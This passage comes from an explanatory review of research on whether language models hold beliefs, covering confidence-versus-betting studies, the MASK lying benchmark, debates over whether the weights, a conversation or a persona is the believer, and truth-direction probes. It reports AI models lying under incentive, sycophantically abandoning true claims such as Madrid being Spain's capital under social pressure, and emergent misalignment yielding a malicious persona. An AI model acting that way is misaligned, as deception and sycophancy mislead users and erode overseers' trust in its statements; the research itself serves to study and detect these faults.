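Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models state and what they do. They used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured seven models' confidence in each outcome, then told the models the market's probability and asked them to bet up to $100. A forecaster who gives an event 60 percent when the market gives it 90 should bet against it, because a "yes" bet costs more than she thinks it is worth. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured in at most 79 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

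Something fairly stable guided the bets, since models mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed how they were supposed to value money, but it wasn't the confidence that the researchers had measured. Perhaps the models sometimes backed the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one that the market had underpriced. The prompt stressed that they should bet in line with their beliefs, which could encourage this mistake. A preliminary test, in which most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, wouldn't have revealed the mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. But the mistake can't fully explain the results if, as Pal and colleagues report, models also often bet against predictions in which they had high confidence.

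In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. A model that acts on its confidence should search more when it is less sure. Most did, but only moderately, and in some cases confidence and searching were practically unrelated. Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods may not measure whatever confidence the models act on, or that the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They suspect both are partly true.

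Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one group. If the diagnosed group turns out to have the disease more often, the model's decision must have used information that its stated probability left out. This test doesn't assume any particular preferences on the model's part, because no one with consistent preferences who acted on the stated probability would show this pattern.

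All four models failed this strict test on all four medical tasks, though the failures were mostly modest. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout, and 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. The average reduction for heart disease was 16 percent, which is harder to dismiss. Higher stated probabilities generally moved decisions in the right direction, with the clear exception of Llama-4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so this test and the probability checks measure different things.

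### Why the studies disagree

Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, two of which had fewer than 10 billion weights. The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested also did badly, and their strongest were newer, so improvements in models probably explain part of the disagreement. They don't explain all of it, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

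The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder estimated each threshold from the model's own choices, so a model that always demands unusually good odds can still count as coherent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) was similarly permissive, finding that models' decisions about taking on contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported, assuming only that they preferred more money to less. Pal and colleagues instead compared each bet with the best possible one. For a model told to maximise its expected winnings, that means staking all $100 on whichever side is underpriced, so when the model and the market nearly agree, a tiny change in stated confidence can turn the best bet into the worst. This method exaggerates some of the mismatches, but although caution about money would explain small bets, it would not explain bets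 on the wrong side.

The two studies had no models in common, so we can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks. Testing the newest models on the Metaculus questions would help.

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes state informative probabilities but fail to act on them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's credence in its answer is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when penalties were high, although a simple rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

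Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found both kinds of fault in models with 12 billion weights or fewer. In one of their cases, a university has to decide whether to help a student who may drop out. Unnecessary help costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so it should help whenever its credence that she will drop out is at least

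100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09.

The small models changed their stated probabilities when costs appeared, even though these costs are not evidence about the student. They also made choices that didn't follow from the probabilities they stated alongside them. Training the models on their original probabilities and the choices those implied made them much more consistent, often in unfamiliar domains too.

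### Beliefs and lies under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* uses the traditional definition of lying, so it has to establish what a model believes before it can call a statement a lie. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when it has no incentive to lie. To test a fact, such as the 2020 American poverty rate of 11.4 percent, the researchers give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate it, and separately ask about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict or the model answers that it doesn't know, they record "no belief" and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

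By this measure, the rate of lying among ten prominent models of early 2025 ranged from 27 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for xAI's Grok 2. The benchmark does not test separately for an intention to deceive, because its designers built that intention into the scenarios. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of the benchmark's six types of scenario, the researchers don't ask for the model's belief, because the prompt already supplies the facts.

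A sceptic could object that MASK only compares a model's statements with its other statements. A model playing a company's press officer may give one answer and the default assistant another, without either being what the model believes. The researchers did ask GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with their verdict in 84 percent of cases, but those answers were also only statements. Better evidence would be a model telling the public that poverty was below 5 percent and then using 11.4 percent to work out how many families needed support. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer the objection, because they suggest that what a capable model says in neutral conditions is a good guide to its decisions. But they didn't put their models under pressure to deceive anyone.

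### Would a sceptic have to agree?

Something can fit Smolin and Wilder's formula without believing anything. A hospital's risk calculator could compute one number from a patient's age and weight and use it for every decision about him. Its choices would be perfectly predictable, but few people would say it believes he is ill. Wilder agrees that predictability alone is not enough and, citing Dennett, adds that we should also be able to predict the system by treating it as a roughly rational agent. Capable language models more plausibly meet this condition than the calculator does, because they handle tasks involving kidney disease, Werewolf and social science even though nobody programmed them to use one number per case.

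A stated probability might also measure something other than belief in the proposition. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence models report is more closely related to how committed they are to an answer than to whether it is right. This commitment could also predict decisions.

Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful concept for predicting what capable models do, and they tested this only on single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Predictions this good might satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist would also want to find a state inside the network that plays the role of z.

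## Which entity would hold the belief, and how stable its beliefs are

If Ana thinks the bakery is open and Ben thinks it is shut, one of them is wrong, but neither is inconsistent. A believer is inconsistent only if it holds both beliefs itself. With people, it is usually easy to tell who holds a belief, because each person has one body and one set of memories. A language model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, none of which has access to the others, and it can speak as a helpful assistant in one and as Aristotle in another. If it answers the same question with "Paris" in one conversation and "Lyon" in another, we have to know what the believer is before we can call it inconsistent.

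Which entity holds the belief affects how we read some of the consistency checks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, for example, Google's models were much less coherent across separate conversations than within one. This means that the model's credences were incoherent if the believer is the trained network, but only that different believers disagreed if each conversation has its own believer.

### The trained weights

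The simplest candidate for the believer is the network with its trained weights. Every conversation uses these weights, and they store whatever the model learned about Paris in training. On this view, a model is inconsistent if it gives conflicting sincere answers in two different conversations.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a candidate other than the weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons for rejecting the weights. First, the weights are an abstract mathematical object, which could exist without any computer running it. Second, they stay the same during a conversation. Third, a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it does. Goldstein and Lederman, who applied interpretationism to chatbots, agree with the third reason.

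That reason is the strongest of the three, but it applies better to some beliefs than others. A model's goals and opinions can change completely with its instructions, while its answer about the capital of France probably changes much less. Someone could credit the weights with beliefs only about matters on which the model gives the same answer in nearly all conversations.

A particular computer is a worse candidate for the entity that holds the belief, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip often handles many users' conversations at once.

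### One conversation

An instance is a model together with the text of one conversation. If the believer is an instance, only contradictions within that conversation count against its having stable beliefs.

Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each continue the conversation from the one before. Threads and instances differ when a company switches models during a conversation, as OpenAI does when GPT-5 sends some messages to a faster model and others to one that reasons at length. The thread survives the switch, so on his view the user is still talking to the same entity. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart although machines around the world implement it.

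Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, describes another of Chalmers's comparisons, with the television series *Severance*, where some people have one personality at work and another at home, with no shared memories. Chalmers is inclined to think that psychological continuity matters more to identity than having the same body. On this view, if a woman's work personality thinks she is single and her home personality knows she is married, neither contradicts herself.

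The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything in a chat model lasts long enough to be a believer of this kind. He argues that all that connects one step of a conversation to the next is the transcript and the fact that the weights are the same. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks attention, which lets the network draw on numbers it computed at earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

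8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links, from eight attention heads in each of 80 layers to each of the 100 tokens before it. Some of what these links carry never appears in the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had written the first word of its line.

Beckmann and Butlin use the same example against Chalmers's threads. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to reprocess the transcript and compute its own internal states, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds in succession. Congdon suspects that one could swap models at every token and still get coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, a consistent conversation is weak evidence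 of a single lasting believer. A model that reads "Paris" in the transcript can keep writing about Paris whether or not it shares any state with the model that wrote the word.

### Playing a character

In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of a chat model as playing a role. On this account, a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun and then denies it while playing Aristotle has not contradicted itself, just as an actor who plays Macbeth has not confessed to murder.

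*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a language model as producing a set of possible characters "in superposition". Suppose a user asks a model to think of an animal, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then asks what it is. If the user runs that last step twice, the model may name a cat the first time and a dog the second, both of which fit its earlier answers. This would be a contradiction only if the model had settled on an animal at the start, and it may not have.

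On this account, the default assistant is also a role, which is a reason to doubt that even a model's ordinary answers express beliefs. But Shanahan doesn't claim to have shown that they don't. He explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he wanted to urge caution and was not taking a metaphysical position.

Chalmers avoids the question of whether a model really believes anything by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers offers the definition only for his new term. He admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. Congdon objects that they are of little use, because telling a model to play a villain can reverse them at once. The objection seems too strong, since anyone who knows about the instruction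 can predict the villain's answers quite well. But the example does suggest that the quasi-beliefs belong to something narrower than the trained network.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters themselves are real, not fictional like Frodo Baggins, and that it may be useful to treat them as having beliefs throughout a conversation. Unlike Frodo, a chat model's character responds to what the user writes.

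Whether a character has beliefs of its own depends partly on what happens inside the model when it plays that character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible ether. They then used probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to score how strongly the model represented each statement as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

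After training on 300 questions answered in character, the model gave in-character answers about its identity 98 percent of the time, but the internal score for statements the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these statements and then challenged it, it stood by the statement 14 percent of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised that figure to 62 percent, but the internal score by only 0.12. So a model can become much more likely to defend a claim while its internal representation of the claim changes little.

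The role play did leave some trace, because its effect on a falsehood depended on whether the character would have accepted it. Still, the results mostly support the comparison with an actor. If anything believed that the ether doesn't exist, it was probably whatever was playing Darwin rather than the character.

### A persona that recurs

Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are more than roles. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that makes sense as a character and can be recognised in other conversations. By this standard, the default assistant is a persona, while Darwin is only a role.

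Part of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, such as librarian and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In Google's Gemma 2, just four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main dimension ran from characters similar to the default assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons. There also seems to be a malicious persona. Models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become malicious on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment changed the model's representation of truth more than role play did. Falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28 on the scale.

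A conversation can also move a model from one persona to another. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their chats. Beckmann and Butlin gave Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B a conversation of this kind and asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited the stored activations for its earlier replies, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests the model recovers its persona partly from its past activations.

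They propose two ways in which a persona could be a believer. The believer might be one persona within one conversation, so that a conversation which drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two. Or it might be the persona wherever it appears, so that all conversations with the assistant involve the same believer. Each candidate sets a different standard for consistency:

| If the believer is | "Paris" and "Lyon" conflict when they come from |
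|---|---|
| The trained weights | Any two conversations |
| One instance | The same conversation, whatever the persona |
| A persona within one instance | The same persona in the same conversation |
| A persona across conversations | The same persona in any conversations |

The last option has the odd consequence that a single believer may hold two incompatible claims at once, if one user tells the assistant one thing about a recent event and another user tells it something incompatible. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a believer has many branches with different experiences, which is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. This reply works for what a model picks up in conversation, but not for what it learned in training. If the assistant answers the same question with "Paris" in one chat and "Lyon" in another, and nothing in either chat explains the difference,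 then the branches' different experiences don't account for the conflict.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises the more basic objection that finding a way to control a trait inside a network doesn't tell us where one mind ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the evidence is preliminary. They also cite a result that favours personas: Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction separating true claims from false ones in a model's activations depends on the persona. The persona is a plausible owner of a belief if changing the persona changes what the network classifies as true. If the classification stays the same, as it mostly did with Darwin, the instance or the weights are more plausible owners. Smolin and Wilder think it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the base model's, since a single line of reasoning can shift a model's credence.

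Some tests don't depend on which entity would hold the belief. If the default assistant affirms something and then sincerely denies it in the same conversation, without changing persona, it is inconsistent on all four views.

### Pressure without evidence

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to produce such reversals. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that giving it up would force changes in the others. They expect people to keep these beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. For example, someone who hears one of Zeno's proofs that motion is impossible may be unable to find the mistake but still believe that things move.

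The researchers chose five elementary propositions: the Earth isn't flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and then eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model by appealing to trust or friendship, arguing that a system trained on text can't know anything for certain, using the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticising how it was arguing. They offered no evidence about Spain or the shape of the Earth, which matters because a believer should change their mind in response to good evidence.

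A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the truth. All the October models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and social pressure alone was enough. Some of the February models resisted that pressure. They pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create and rejected the premise behind it, even when the user threatened to leave. But the researchers eventually found a sequence of challenges that made each of them give way, usually by getting the model to concede a general point about its knowledge and then apply it to the particular claim.

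Sokol and colleagues conclude that these propositions were not core beliefs for the models under the conditions tested. They don't conclude that the models have no beliefs, or even that they have no core beliefs.

The study does show that a model's stated position can collapse without any evidence against it, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers ran five conversations for each model and proposition and counted the model as giving way if it did so in any of them. If it gives way in each run with probability *q*, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

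1 − (1 − q)⁵.

For q = 0.2, this is about 0.67, so a model that holds firm four times out of five would usually count as giving way, as would one that always gives way. The researchers also didn't apply the same pressure to less central facts. A model might fail this test even if it changed its answer about the shape of the Earth much less often than its answer about the date of a minor battle.

Giving way to a user is also more reasonable for some of these propositions than for others. A country can move its capital after a model's training ends, so a model has some reason to listen to a user who insists that Spain's capital is Barcelona. It has no such reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

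### Agreeing aloud

When a model changes its answer after being challenged, it may have had no belief about the question. It may have had a belief so weak that general doubts were enough to change it. Or it may still hold the belief and only say that it agrees with the challenger.

Sokol and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that chat models tend to agree with an opinion the user has expressed, whether or not it is true. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it probably arose because raters preferred agreeable answers. It is a habit in how the model treats users, and the model could acquire it without any change in what it registers about Spain.

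The difference between the two groups of models fits this explanation. OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. The newer models were better at resisting social pressure in particular, and the older ones had probably also learned that the Earth is round. But the companies changed much else between the two groups, so the study can't identify the cause. Sycophancy explains less about the models that resisted friendship and then gave way to scepticism. They may have been agreeing with a more sophisticated user, or they may have treated "I can't prove that my sources are reliable" as a reason to suspend judgement about everything.

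People also say things they don't believe when under pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people who did the task alone almost never got it wrong. Some said afterwards that they had seen the right answer but didn't want to stand out, and others had begun to doubt their own eyes. When participants could write their answers privately, far fewer went along with the group. We still think the people who conformed had beliefs about the lines. Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through their series of challenges, so we don't know how much better people would do.

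Asking the model again in a new conversation is the obvious counterpart to Asch's private answer. It would almost certainly answer "Madrid", since the first conversation didn't change its weights. If the weights are the believer, this shows that the belief persisted. But if each instance is a separate believer, the new answer comes from a different one and isn't evidence about what the instance that changed its answer believed.

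A better test would continue the same conversation. After the model has agreed that Barcelona is Spain's capital, the user could ask it to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament. If it books a hotel in Madrid, it probably agreed only in words. If it books one in Barcelona, the change has spread beyond the claim it was pressed to make, though it might still be playing along. In one of the study's conversations, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Beliefs spread to related claims, but Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that make-believe does too.

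It would also help to know whether models returned to the truth when the pressure eased. The paper is unclear about this. According to its methods section, the researchers stopped once a model gave in, but according to a caption, the conversations continued for 20 turns regardless. Sokol and colleagues suggest also examining the activations to see whether the model's representation of the claim changes when it gives in.

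## Looking for a representation of truth inside the model

When a chat model gives in to a user and agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, we can't tell from its answer whether it has changed its mind or is only being agreeable. We might be able to tell from the network's activations. If the network marks sentences as true or false while it processes them, and it keeps marking "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" as false throughout the conversation, then the model probably agreed only in words.

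Herrmann and Levinstein say that the model has an internal representation of truth if it also uses such marks to work out what to output. They accept that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without looking inside their heads. But with people we have plenty of behaviour to go on and little access to the brain, and they think it is the other way round with a language model.

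### Training a probe

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because the activations there can depend on the whole sentence.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

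total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The language model doesn't change, and the probe receives only its activations. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose there were only two, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0. A sentence with activations of 1.5 and 0.8 has a total of 2(1.5) − 0.8 = 2.2, so it scores 0.90. A sentence with activations of −0.5 and 1.2 has a total of −2.2 and scores 0.10. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a sentence's score depends on how far along that direction it lies. If true and false sentences separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

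The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations contain information that separates the true sentences in the test from the false ones. But the model might not use that information, and the information might be about something that only correlates with truth in those sentences.

### A probe that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, using about 6,000 sentences on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, using two small models from Meta. A probe trained only on other topics can't have memorised any chemistry, so if it can sort true sentences about the elements from false ones, it must be relying on something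 the model computed.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30B, and added a set of sentences about capitals. Its accuracy on new topics ranged from 69 to 97 percent. But the sentences contained few negations, so they made some, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on general scientific facts but only about 40 percent of the time on the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on data that also included the original version of every test sentence and 550 negated sentences about companies. The new probes were right only 53 to 60 percent of the time.

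A probe that detected truth would not do worse than guessing on negated sentences, so these probes must have picked up some other property that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. One candidate is whether the things a sentence mentions are usually associated. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated whether the sentence says that the Earth orbits the sun or that it doesn't. A probe that responded to this association would therefore classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

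Adding negated sentences to the training data would remove this coincidence, but not others. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to training a classifier on photographs of cows in fields and camels in deserts. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe is especially prone to this because its training sentences need labels that everyone can agree on, which excludes sentences like "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Most of the true sentences that remain are also easy to check online, widely believed and in textbooks, so a probe could respond to any of these properties and still do well. If a label is wrong, such a probe might even do better than one that tracked the truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data counted it as a fact that humans have five senses, which many textbooks say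 but is not clearly true.

Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own. Training likewise rewards a probe for correctly classifying sentences as true or false, however it transforms the model's activations to do so.

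### Negation consistency as a training signal

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find a representation of truth without using labels. They pointed out that people can't label sentences whose truth they don't know, which are the cases where it would be most useful to know what a model has learned. They replaced labels with negation consistency. If a network represents truth, it should give a statement and its negation opposite values.

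Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in which one is true, but also in their last word, which a probe could easily detect. To hide this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then gives the two texts scores of p and q, and training tries to minimise a penalty, called the loss:

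loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the scores is close to zero. For some possible scores, the loss is:

| p | q | (p − (1 − q))² | min(p, q)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
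| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although they contain opposite answers to whether cats are mammals. Swapping p and q never changes the loss, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. At best, the method can sort the answers into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true.

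Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests they tried both labellings and reported whichever was more accurate, so the accuracy could never fall below 50 percent. They suggest that sentences with "and" could show which group is false without labels. If we join a true statement to a false one with "and", the result is false, so the group it falls into should be the false one.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the scores are also not credences. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

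Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. When they excluded a model that had been trained on most of these sets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular words, and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. In one experiment, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the input. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's stayed above 80 percent. The model may have had the right answers but copied the mistakes it had just read. But the models generally behaved much the same when the answers at the start were correct, so the unusual input itself may have caused the fall.

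### Other features that pass the test

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences and their negations, the loss was very low but the accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of about 0.98 and negated ones about 0.02. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the loss almost perfectly because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. This happened even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent it.

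Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p = h and q = 1 − h. The loss is then

(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

the lowest possible. So even a perfect score on the loss doesn't show that a probe has anything to do with truth.

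The proof shows that such a probe could exist, not that training would produce it. To test what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the added word had a larger effect on them.

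The banana test was artificial, so the researchers tried a more natural one. They told the model that someone called Alice was an expert on reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her opinion of each text. Almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on the texts where her outlook would affect it.

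The Alice experiments are more worrying than the banana one, because a language model often has to track what someone thinks. Farquhar and colleagues expect that even improved methods will sometimes find what a simulated character knows instead of what the model knows. It is hard to use consistency to tell the two apart, since a sensible character's opinions are also consistent.

Consistency also may not explain the method's original success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that taking the direction in which the pairs differ most works 97 or 98 percent as well as the original method. On this account, the method worked only when truth was the most prominent difference between the texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, proposes a way to address this weakness.

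### Four requirements

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues on a form of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that neither is enough. They proposed that a representation has to meet four requirements to count as belief-like, and that it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

A belief-like representation should be accurate about matters on which we expect the model to be right, mainly because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. If its internal "beliefs" about geography were mostly wrong and it still planned excellent trips, something else would have to explain the trips. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, given what the model has read, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any set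 of sentences we can label, as we saw with the negated sentences.

The representation should also be coherent across negation and rewording, and Herrmann and Levinstein add that it must cover combinations of sentences. If we can read off what the model believes about "Paris is in France" and about "Proust was a French author", the same method should work on the two joined by "and". Without coherence, we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be, because the answer would depend on how we phrased the sentence. But coherence alone can't show that a representation tracks truth, since a representation of what most people believe may be just as coherent.

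Uniformity requires the representation to work in the same way for different subjects. Nobody has a list of established truths about job candidates on which to train a probe, so the company that uses a model to interview them would have to train one on cities and chemistry and hope that it works for people. The probe can work for people only if the model represents truth about them in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly about our convenience. A model could track truth by a different mechanism for every subject, and in a sense it would still have beliefs, but we would have no general way to find them. Uniformity alone also proves little, since a network could represent how popular a claim is in the same way for every subject.

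Finally, the model has to use the representation as a belief. The uncle's case shows what goes wrong without this. But models also use many representations that aren't beliefs. If we edit a network's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the network should follow the word with "is" instead of "are", and nobody would call that a change of belief. Use of a belief is also harder to recognize, because an honest speaker and a liar can use the same true belief to make opposite statements. We therefore can't predict how a belief will affect the output without knowing what the model is trying to do.

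### Changing the activations

A direction in a network's activations could be informative to researchers who read it but have no effect on the output. Similarly, a doctor can tell from a patient's yellow skin that his liver is failing, but covering the yellow with make-up won't help the liver. More reading won't show whether the direction affects the output, so researchers have to change the activations, as they did with the Othello network.

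Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with a very simple probe. They took the average activations for true sentences and for false ones, and used the difference between the averages as the truth direction:

d = average(true) − average(false).

To test whether a model uses d, a researcher asks it whether a false sentence is true, adds d to the activations while the model processes the sentence, and checks whether "true" becomes a more probable answer. For a true sentence, the researcher subtracts d and checks for the opposite change. Marks and Tegmark found that such edits could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They also found that d classified new sentences about as well as the directions found by other kinds of probe, but editing along d changed the output more. So two probes can be equally good at classifying sentences as true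 or false even if the model relies more on the direction found by one of them.

This is evidence that the model uses the representation, but it is narrow. The model's task was to say whether a sentence was true, and an edit could change the answer by making the word "true" more likely without affecting anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test. A model reads that it is raining and has to choose between taking an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The researcher edits its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now chooses the newspaper, the edit has changed a decision even though nobody asked the model what was true. To rule out general damage, the researcher should also check that an equally large edit in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, and that the model can still answer unrelated questions. Herrmann and Levinstein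 wrote in 2024 that nobody had comprehensive tests of this sort.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows in a small artificial network how training on prediction could produce a truth direction that the network uses. The network reads one statement and then completes another. If the first statement is true, the second probably is too, so the network predicts better by giving the true completion a higher probability. After "Rome is in Italy", for example, it should give "France" a higher probability as the completion of "Lyon is in". In this network, true statements produce smaller activations overall than false ones. A later step rescales the activations to a standard size, which turns this difference into greater confidence and creates the truth direction. The paper proves that the direction would not exist without this step. The direction appeared even when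 all the training statements were true. A full-sized model might not work this way.

### Why negation reversed the probes

Marks and Tegmark also found that a probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences about one topic worked on both kinds about other topics, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences still failed on negated ones. This left open whether models have one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of sentence. Separate directions would count against uniformity.

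Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the pattern with two directions. One, which we can call G, points from false to true for every sentence. The other, H, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. A sentence's activations are then approximately

a = m + tG + tnH,

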